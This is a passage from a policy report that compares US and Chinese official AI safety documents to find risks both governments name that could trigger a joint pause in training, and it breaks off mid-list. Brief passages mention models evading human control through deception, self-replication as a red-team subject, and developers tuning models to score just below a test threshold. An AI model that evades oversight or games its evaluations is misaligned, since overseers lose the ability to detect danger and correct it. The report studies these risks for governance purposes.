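# Catastrophic AI risks named in both US and Chinese official AI safety documents

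## The documents compared and the force they have

The governments of the United States and China have each published lists of the dangers they see in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The American lists come from executive orders, guidance from a measurement agency and, since 2025, a national action plan. The Chinese lists come mainly from a standards committee, which has issued a new edition of its framework every September since 2024. Texts from both governments include help with weapons of mass destruction, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems.

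Any future US-Chinese agreement to slow AI development would need a *shared trigger*, a condition that both governments accept in advance and that obliges both to pause or limit AI training if it occurs. The obvious place to look for one is among the dangers that both already name in official documents. But an executive order, a technical guideline and a one-page pledge by company heads can use the same words and create very different commitments, so comparing their wording requires first establishing what force each document has.

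### Basic terms

A *risk category* is a type of harm, such as help with biological weapons, that an official list names. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass death or of harm to a whole society, as distinct from harm to individual users. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being one when better models appear.

*Misuse* means that a person uses an AI model to do harm. The model does what the user wants, so the danger comes from the user's intent. Specialists use the term *uplift* for how much more a person can do with the model than without it. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against or beyond human direction in a way people cannot readily stop. This can happen without a malicious user. One event can involve both misuse and loss of control, as when a criminal releases an AI agent (a system that plans and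 carries out tasks with little supervision) and then cannot stop it.

Translation also complicates the comparison, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which in English tends to suggest accidents and faults, and "security", which tends to suggest attackers. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, publishes its framework in both languages. On the cover of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), *anquan* is translated as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name and as "Safety" in the title.

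### The American texts

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Executive orders bind federal agencies, but this one also placed requirements on companies through the Defense Production Act of 1950. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of *dual-use foundation models*, the order's term for general models that could pose serious security risks. The definition gave three examples of such risks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

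President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, lists the revocation among his administration's achievements and says the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The revocation ended the reporting duty, and the order's definition no longer states American policy, though it is still worth reading for its exact wording.

The next group of texts comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that does not regulate AI developers. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 gives organisations of any kind a voluntary procedure for finding, measuring and managing the risks of the AI they build or use. In July 2024 NIST added a generative AI profile (AI 600-1), which applies the procedure to models that produce text, images and other content and lists twelve risks.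 That month it also published draft guidance on misuse (AI 800-1) for developers of dual-use foundation models, and it published a second draft in January 2025.

Trump's revocation removed the presidential instructions behind NIST's later work but did not itself withdraw the publications. The Action Plan directs NIST to revise the Risk Management Framework by deleting references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics involves weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the instruction does not affect the catastrophic risk categories.

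NIST continues to issue voluntary guidance, including a draft profile on cybersecurity for AI released in December 2025. The law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, in *NIST issues draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that NIST's standards often influence what regulators and industry regard as best practice. Such guidance usually gains weight in the United States through imitation, without a set route into law.

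The Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, is a programme for the executive branch. Most of it consists of "recommended policy actions" assigned to named agencies, and it places no direct duty on AI developers. The risks relevant to this report appear in a short passage on national security. There, the administration names cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons as areas where the most powerful systems may soon pose new dangers, and gives one office the lead in testing for them.

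That office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the rhetoric changed with the name, but the core work of evaluating frontier models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks stayed much the same. As of May 2026, the center had no permanent basis in law. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed.

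The plan tasks CAISI with evaluating American frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also tasks CAISI with looking for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, helping to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and studying how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. This combination is awkward for an agreement with China, because the body with the most relevant technical knowledge for a joint test is also one that Beijing has reason to regard as an examiner of Chinese products. The plan's chapter on diplomacy also has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

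Companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily and can decline to take part. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated their agreements to fit the Action Plan. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Together, these arrangements give evaluators more access than most voluntary schemes do.

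*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes work beyond weapons and hacking, including an AI Agent Standards Initiative for the secure adoption of agents and a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

Tom's Hardware noted reports that the administration was considering an executive order in the spring of 2026 to make review mandatory. The order that Trump signed on 2 June instead set up a voluntary pre-release security review, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *White House Executive Order on AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Security* (2026). That briefing is machine-generated, so it is weak evidence for the order's details.

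Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that by early August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models. The White House did not publish the text at the time, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If China cannot read the framework, it is of little use as a common standard, however good the tests are.

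The newest American text is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. On a single page, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains, the companies accept four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the model
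- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and oversees the controls

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text allows it to be incorporated into laws or regulations later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that it does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, so Microsoft, whose models CAISI may test, is not a party to the accord.

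### The Chinese texts

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, twelve days before Biden signed his order. It is a short diplomatic declaration of principles addressed to other governments, and it creates no duties for Chinese companies. The Chinese government released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. This plan is also a diplomatic document, and it makes non-binding proposals for international cooperation. The US government had published its own Action Plan three days earlier. Despite its similar title, the American plan has a different purpose, since it assigns work to American agencies.

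The detailed Chinese list of risks comes from TC260. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, guides the committee's work on AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) appeared on 9 September 2024. Its stated aims are to implement Xi's initiative and to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, international organisations, companies and others. Unlike the American plan, which addresses officials, Framework 1.0 addresses the people who build and use AI. It pairs a classification of risks with technical countermeasures and ends with guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

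Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC, organised the drafting, and the acknowledgments list research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The CAC's announcement calls the framework a "technical document" of the committee, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Geopolitechs likens the first edition to a toolbox or a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

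According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes were a third class for risks from AI's wider effects on society and the environment, a scheme for grading risks, and guidelines arranged by stage of a system's life cycle. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

Framework 2.0 was the latest edition until 14 September 2026, when TC260 released Framework 3.0 at the opening of the annual Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC. The new edition keeps the sequence of risk classification, technical response and wider governance, and has a separate risk-management framework for AI agents.

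Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar whose account appears in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, sees the move to agents and robots that carry out tasks as the focus of the third edition. Much of the published English-language analysis stops at Framework 2.0 and so misses this change.

None of the three editions is binding. TC260 describes what developers and users "should" do, and the frameworks contain no penalties. Chinese companies still have reason to read them closely because of what the committee does next.

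### How guidance becomes a binding standard

In China, mandatory national standards are legally binding. Recommended standards are voluntary unless a regulator requires compliance with them in a rule or an approval procedure. TC260 drafts both kinds in its field, so a framework can serve as its plan for later standards that companies must follow.

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe this route in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 released a draft map of the technical standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect. The process began sooner after the second edition, with TC260 inviting organisations within ten days to help draft a formal standard for classifying and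 grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with NIST's Risk Management Framework, since both are guidance without legal force, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much sooner.

The labelling example shows only that the route works for a subject the authorities already wanted to control. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that the framework's nearly thirty risks do not carry equal political weight. It is also far easier to write a rule requiring companies to label synthetic video, and to check that they comply, than to do the same for AI systems escaping control. Including a catastrophic risk in a TC260 framework makes a binding standard on it more likely, but not certain.

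There was some sign by 2026 that the route could be used for more serious risks. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

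China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The text is unfinished, so it is not yet clear how far the standard would apply to the training of frontier models, as opposed to the operation of finished agents.

Much of TC260's other work concerns everyday use of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI Browser Security* (2026) records a two-week consultation in the summer of 2026, and USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes advice to individual users on problems such as inaccurate or misleading output.

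The Cybersecurity Law ranks above the standards. China's legislature amended it in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, adding a provision that commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Unlike the frameworks, the provision is law, but it is too general to specify what a developer must do about any particular catastrophic risk.

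### Domestic roadmap or diplomacy

An American negotiator can infer more from Framework 2.0 if it was written for Chinese officials than if it was written for foreigners. A text for domestic agencies is a better guide to what Chinese experts believe and what regulators will do, because a diplomatic text may instead state what China wants others to hear.

Sheehan and Singer find evidence for both readings. The first edition was released under Xi's international initiative, both editions have official English translations, and a few passages call for cooperation across borders, such as sharing information on new threats. But the first edition has produced domestic standards, and TC260 presented Framework 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China introduced a different initiative on AI cooperation. Sheehan and Singer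 conclude that the framework is mainly a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy. It also offers an example to other countries, but does not prepare for any specific international agreement.

This conclusion helps the case for a shared trigger by making it more likely that Chinese specialists take the listed dangers seriously. It also weakens the case, because it means that nobody chose the wording with a treaty in mind. A phrase that resembles an American one may have been written for a Chinese standards drafter who would give it a different meaning.

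Events in 2026 slightly complicate the domestic reading. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited Framework 3.0 on 15 September, the day after its release, when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers. At the time, Xi was expected to visit Washington later that month. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), written for foreign readers, attributed the framework to "the Chinese government", a grander description than the CAC gave the previous version.

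The timing is weak evidence, because TC260 had used the same September event in both previous years. But Guo's answer shows that Chinese diplomats now cite the framework as evidence of their government's position, which makes it harder for them to dismiss it in talks as a technical committee's work.

### Current standing

| Document | Issuer and date | Force | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
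| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, January 2023 | Voluntary | In use; revision ordered in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden, October 2023 | Bound agencies; reporting duty for some developers | Revoked January 2025 |
| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | NIST, July 2024 | Voluntary | Companion to the Risk Management Framework |
| Misuse guidance (AI 800-1) | NIST, July 2024 and January 2025 | Voluntary | Second draft |
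| AI Action Plan | White House, July 2025 | Assigns tasks to agencies | Current |
| Hacking-capability test framework | White House, August 2026 | Voluntary | Final, unpublished when CBS News reported |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | Trump and six companies, September 2026 | Voluntary pledge | Current |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | President Xi, October 2023 | Diplomatic declaration | Current |
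| Framework 1.0 | TC260, September 2024 | Guidance | Replaced by 2.0 |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chinese government, July 2025 | Diplomatic proposal | Current |
| Framework 2.0 | TC260, September 2025 | Guidance | Replaced by 3.0 |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | National legislature, October 2025 | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
| Framework 3.0 | TC260, September 2026 | Guidance | Latest edition |

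Framework 3.0 is a fairly clear choice for China's current text, because it is the latest official classification of AI risks and the Foreign Ministry has cited it. The first two editions help show when the classification changed. A danger that appears in all three editions has a firmer place in Chinese thinking than one that first appeared in 2026. The law, ministry policies and mandatory standards are better guides than the Framework to what Chinese companies must do.

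The United States has no equivalent single document. The Action Plan is the fullest public statement of which national security risks the Trump administration wants the government to test for, and CAISI's evaluations put it into practice. The accord is more recent and has the president's signature, but it records what six companies have promised to monitor. Together, the Action Plan and the accord give the best available picture of the American position. Executive Order 14110 reflects an earlier administration's view, so a match between its wording and a Chinese text does not show that Washington and Beijing agree now.

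US terminology for AI is unsettled. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to Business Standard, the order calls for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, which puts the deadline in late November 2026.

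## What a risk category needs before it can be a trigger

Suppose the US and China agreed on what to do if any model from either country scored above a set mark on a named test. Both governments would order their developers to stop all training runs above a set size until inspectors from both countries had examined the model. This agreement would be a shared trigger because it sets the condition in advance and binds both governments, whichever country's model meets it.

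Several weaker arrangements are easy to confuse with a trigger. One is a shared worry, where two governments name the same danger but attach no consequence to it. That may be enough to start talks, but neither government has to do anything if the danger arrives.

A domestic reporting rule requires companies to give information to their own government. They can usually continue the activity they report, and the other government learns nothing. Biden's 2023 order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines. Washington would have learned about some Chinese training runs under such rules, without Beijing learning about any American ones.

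An incident alert comes after something has gone wrong. A week after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 published practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. The US-China incident channel of September 2026 is also for alerts. One government could use it to tell the other that a trigger's condition had been met, but the recipient would not have to act unless the two had separately agreed on a response.

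### The four tests

The checklist below was made for this comparison, and neither government uses it. A risk category could serve as a shared trigger if the answer to every question is yes.

1. Do both governments name the risk in texts that are still current?
2. Do the texts describe the same path to harm, so that a limit would restrain the same actor on both sides?
3. Is there an observable sign that the danger has arrived, either a measured capability or an event?
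4. Does the text oblige someone to act when the sign appears?

The first test is the easiest to pass, because a government commits itself to very little by naming a danger. Passing it still matters in a negotiation, since a diplomat can quote the other side's own document. Biden's revoked order doesn't count, because the test requires a current document.

A path to harm consists of who or what causes the harm, by what steps, and to whom. If one government fears criminals who misuse a model and the other fears the first government's army, both may write "AI-enabled weapons" but want to restrain different people. Translation can hide this mismatch. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. Chinese writers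 generally define control and treat its absence as loss of control, which can mean that a machine no longer operates by its set rules or that people can no longer manage it. A faulty factory robot fits the first meaning. Biden's order gave a much narrower example, a model that permits evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Neither a test for deception nor an inspection for mechanical faults would catch both problems.

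For the third test, the sign could be a measured capability or an event such as an attack. Measuring a capability can give warning before anyone is harmed, but the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try, and a developer can aim to score just below the threshold. An event is harder to dismiss, but by then the damage has begun, and the two governments may disagree about whose model was responsible. The government whose companies are behind has more to gain from a pause, so it has a reason to claim that the condition has been met, while the government whose companies are ahead has a reason to deny it. The sign therefore has to be something both governments can check without relying on each other's word.

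A category partly passes the fourth test if it comes with a duty to report, because that duty settles who must act and when. A full pass requires a duty to pause or limit training.

### Biden's order: counting computation

The American text with the most precise sign is the order that Trump revoked. The Commerce Department was to decide which models and computing clusters fell under the reporting duty and to update its criteria regularly. Until it did so, companies had to report on any model that met either of these conditions:

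- training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps counted over the whole of training
- training had used more than 10²³ operations and mainly biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a small model that specialises in biology could be dangerous without being good at anything else. A third threshold applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network running at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

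The duty began before training did. Companies had to tell the government on a continuing basis about training that was planned or under way and how they protected it from attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and how they secured them. They also had to hand over the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and describe what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the order listed the subjects on which companies had to share any results they had:

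- help for non-state groups in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model could copy or spread itself

According to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's reading of the text, the amount of computation determined which models companies had to report on, while the required information concerned dual-use foundation models, which the order defined by their dangerous abilities. Computation identified the models worth examining, and red-team tests were meant to show whether they were dangerous. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse. That is a sensible rule for a trigger too, because users can sometimes remove or get around safeguards.

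But the order set no pass mark for the tests. If testers had found that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the developer would have had to report the result along with any countermeasures. The reporting provisions would not have required it to stop training.

### Framework 2.0: grading by use

TC260 took longer to develop a risk scale. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts Framework 1.0, which sorted risks by type without ranking them, with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk with different rules for each. Framework 1.0 did include the idea of a threshold, but gave no number for it. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* describes a proposal that developers file a record with the authorities for systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had reached "a certain threshold", or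 that served specific industries.

In Framework 2.0, the committee introduced a way to grade risks by three factors, which Sheehan and Singer give as the level of intelligence (how capable the system is), the nature of the application (what people use it for) and its scale (how widely they use it). SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

A scale like this needs detailed rules before two assessors can be expected to give the same system the same grade. Those rules are to come from a national standard, "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", for which TC260 sought drafters in September 2025. The word "Application" suggests that the standard will cover finished products and services rather than training runs. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and note that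 its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it, so a hospital system and a banking system could eventually be graded on different versions of the scale.

Framework 3.0 has since replaced this edition, so the 2025 scheme is better evidence of TC260's approach than of its current wording.

### One model under both schemes

A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed the main threshold in Biden's order by a factor of five. A cluster just large enough to meet the order's hardware threshold would need 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days, to train the model at the cluster's theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at 40 percent of it, training would take about 145 days. The developer would know long before the end of training that the model would exceed the threshold, and an outsider who knew the size of the cluster could roughly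 estimate when.

The table compares this model with two others. It treats Biden's order as if it were still in force. The Chinese grades are only illustrative, because assessors would need the detailed standard to give exact ones.

| Case | Biden's order | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, still in training | Developer must report | No application or users to assess yet |
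| Same model, finished, with a few hundred users in research | Developer must report | Probably a lower grade |
| Same model, helping to run a national power grid | Developer must report | Probably a higher grade |
| General model, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, doing the same job on the grid | No report on the model | Probably a higher grade |
| Model trained mainly on protein sequences, 2 × 10²³ operations, in one laboratory | Developer must report | Small scale, so the grade depends mostly on the other two factors |

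The American scheme measures the computation used to train a model. This is useful for a trigger because anyone who can count chips and hours can estimate the figure, and a government can apply it during training. But the figure is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold each year. The threshold can also catch a large but harmless model. And the figure stays the same when someone connects the model to a power grid, although the possible damage changes.

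Framework 2.0 has the opposite strength. It grades a system by the consequences of a failure in the setting where people use it, which is what a regulator of hospitals or power stations needs to know. This grade comes too late to trigger a pause in training, because a model in training has no application and no users. Two of the three factors therefore cannot be measured, and the third, the level of intelligence, is the one most in need of an agreed test. The scheme could also give a low grade to a very dangerous model that only a few people use, though a single user may be enough to start an epidemic.

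Neither scheme contained an order to halt. The American reporting duty was the same at 5 × 10²⁶ operations as at 5 × 10²⁸, and even the top Chinese grade carries no instruction to stop training. The closest thing to a stop order is in Framework 2.0, where TC260 recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for "extreme situations", which Sheehan and Singer describe as a countermeasure to loss of control. These devices would shut down a running system but would not stop a developer from training the next one. Geopolitechs also mentions version rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version, among the measures for the research and development stage. Rollback is closer to the training process, but the developer would decide whether to use it.

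### Newer signs and duties

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 replaced counting computation with testing what a system can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies are to use a classified benchmarking process to measure a system's ability in cyber operations and decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". In principle, this is a better indicator of danger than computation because it measures the dangerous ability directly. But it covers only cyber operations, and China cannot see the benchmarks.

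The duty is also weaker than the one in Biden's order because developers can decline it. They may give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if agencies set the criteria too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. The review also takes place only before release, so a model could complete its training without being reviewed.

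The administration has gone further in at least one case, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the same July 2026 analysis. This shows that Washington will restrict a model when it is worried enough, even though the order's language is voluntary. The precedent is only partly useful for a shared trigger, because the restriction applied to access, not training, and there is no published condition that China could use to predict the next such decision or demand one.

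Outside government, some developers and researchers already pair numbers with consequences or publish the numbers for others to use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, a voluntary company policy, ties measured alert thresholds to response plans. In China, the research group Concordia AI launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026. The following month, AI Safety in China reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is the kind of public sign the third test requires, but no official text obliges either government to respond to it.

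### Unreliable output: one label, two problems

Unreliable output, an ordinary risk, shows why all four tests are necessary. Both governments want AI systems to give dependable answers. Geopolitechs lists "hallucinated outputs", false statements that a model presents as fact, among the risks in Framework 2.0. Biden's order warned that "mistakes" by AI could harm patients and cost consumers money. Among current American texts, Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 2026 tells national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Unreliable output therefore passes the first test, though somewhat narrowly.

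This risk category fails the second requirement. The Chinese framework covers AI used across society, while the American memorandum covers systems that soldiers and intelligence analysts rely on. A limit based on the Chinese framework would therefore fall mainly on companies that serve the public, and one based on the American memorandum would fall mainly on agencies that buy AI for national security. Because China controls political content, the two governments might also disagree about which answers are wrong, such as answers about a disputed historical event.

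A sign would be easier to find, at least for questions with undisputed answers, because testers could put 1,000 of them to a model and count the mistakes. An error rate of 2 percent would be tolerable in a tool that recommends films but alarming in one that calculates drug doses. Because the danger depends on the use, no single error rate could serve both governments as a sign that a catastrophe was near.

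The existing duties do not lead to a pause either. In his order, Biden promised to enforce consumer protection law against harms from AI, which would hold whoever sold or used the faulty product responsible, and TC260's framework offers guidance. Stopping training would be a poor remedy in any case, because the unreliable model would stay in use while work on a more accurate successor stopped.

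## The full risk lists side by side

Most entries on the official lists, like unreliable output, concern everyday harms to users, companies and public debate. Catastrophic risks take up only a few lines in each country's lists. The remaining entries still matter to a negotiator because some describe the other country's technology or policies as the danger.

### The American lists

NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1) gives its twelve risks in alphabetical order, so a risk's position does not indicate its importance:

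- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts, mainly from the energy that training and running models consume
- harmful bias and homogenisation (outputs that become too uniform)
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on a system and emotional attachment to it
- information integrity, which covers misinformation and disinformation
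- information security, which covers both hackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning untraceable or poorly checked parts from outside suppliers

Only the entries on CBRN and information security lead directly to a catastrophic risk. Loss of control has no entry. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so the omission does not mean its experts judged loss of control unlikely.

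The US Action Plan mentions risks across its chapters on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy rather than in a numbered list. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, they include the theft of American AI technology by hackers and insiders, poisoned training data, fake evidence in court and foreign components in data centres. The plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and recommends research on interpretability and control to address it.

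### The Chinese lists

TC260 classifies risks by where they arise. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has 26 entries, divided equally between *inherent* risks, which come from the technology itself, and *application* risks, which come from its use. The inherent risks fall into three groups:

- models and algorithms: opaque reasoning, bias, poor robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, and inputs designed to mislead a model
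- data: illegal collection, harmful or poisoned training data, careless labelling by annotators, and leaks
- systems: software flaws and backdoors, insecure computing infrastructure, and disruption of the supply chain

The application risks fall into four:

- cyberspace: harmful content, deception about what is real, leaks by careless staff, cyberattacks, and flaws that spread when developers reuse a model
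- the real world: failures in sectors such as energy and transport, ordinary crime, and misuse of dual-use technology, including weapons of mass destruction
- cognition: "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing preferences, and cognitive warfare
- ethics: discrimination, disruption of the traditional social order, and AI that becomes uncontrollable

The committee had no separate class for catastrophic risks. It put uncontrollable AI in the same group as changing attitudes to employment and fertility, and weapons of mass destruction in the same group as gambling and drugs.

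The third branch, new in Framework 2.0, covers *derivative* risks. Geopolitechs lists examples such as job losses, the electricity use of data centres, students' loss of creativity and, in the extreme case, a self-aware AI beyond human control. Geopolitechs describes this branch as part of the first edition too, but the text of Framework 1.0 has only the two branches above.

The second edition also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. TC260 warns that a flaw in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and that these models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

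### Where the entries match

The table compares the topics in AI 600-1, the Action Plan and the first two editions of China's framework. SESEC notes that Framework 2.0 keeps the overall structure of Framework 1.0 and adds detail, so the Chinese column lists the original entries and marks later additions. "Weaker in US" means American officials treat the topic mainly as a research or policy task, or have ordered its removal from related guidance.

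| Risk | American texts | Chinese texts | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | AI 600-1, Action Plan | 1.0, expanded in 2.0 | Both |
| Cyberattacks using AI | AI 600-1, Action Plan | 1.0 | Both |
| Attacks on AI systems | AI 600-1, Action Plan | 1.0 | Both |
| Unreliable output | AI 600-1 | 1.0 | Both |
| Privacy and data leaks | AI 600-1 | 1.0 | Both |
| Intellectual property | AI 600-1 | 1.0, within other entries | Both |
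| Violent or extremist content | AI 600-1 | 1.0, within other entries | Both |
| Over-reliance and emotional attachment | AI 600-1 | Added in 2.0 | Both |
| Foreign influence on public opinion | Action Plan | 1.0, as cognitive warfare | Both, with different suspects |
| Loss of human control | Action Plan, as a research task | 1.0, expanded in 2.0 | Weaker in US |
| Discrimination | AI 600-1; plan orders deletion of diversity references | 1.0 | Weaker in US |
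| False or misleading content | AI 600-1; plan orders deletion of misinformation references | 1.0 | Weaker in US |
| Energy use and climate | AI 600-1; plan orders deletion of climate references | Added in 2.0 | Weaker in US |
| Job losses | Action Plan, as a subject for study and retraining | Brief in 1.0, expanded in 2.0 | Weaker in US |
| Flaws spread by reused or open models | AI 600-1, in general terms; plan promotes open models | 1.0, expanded in 2.0 | Weaker in US |
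| Foreign technology in domestic systems | Action Plan | 1.0, as backdoors in general | Weaker in China |
| Political content and social order | No entry | 1.0 | China only |
| Foreign export controls on chips and software | No entry; plan tightens American controls | 1.0 | China only |
| Ideological bias in models | Action Plan | No entry | US only |
| Armed forces' own use of AI | No entry; plan encourages it | No entry in 1.0 | Neither |

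Each of NIST's twelve risks has at least a loose counterpart in China's framework, although obscene content falls under a general entry on illegal and damaging output. NIST's list, however, has nothing like the Chinese entries on social order or foreign export controls.

A match in the table means only that both governments name the topic, which is the first of the four tests for a trigger. Telling whether they understand it the same way takes closer reading.

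### Two systematic comparisons

In 2024, two teams of researchers coded American and Chinese documents passage by passage. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. Sixteen of the documents came from companies. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each country told its domestic audience.

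The researchers extracted 430 passages and tagged each with the risks and forms of governance it mentioned. They took most of their categories from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and policies, and added one for "dangerous capabilities", which covers CBRN weapons, hacking, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication. Two of them then independently graded the overlap in each category and settled disagreements by discussion. The overlap was strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but had important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings. The eight risk categories came out as follows:

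- strong overlap: lack of transparency for users, and poor reliability
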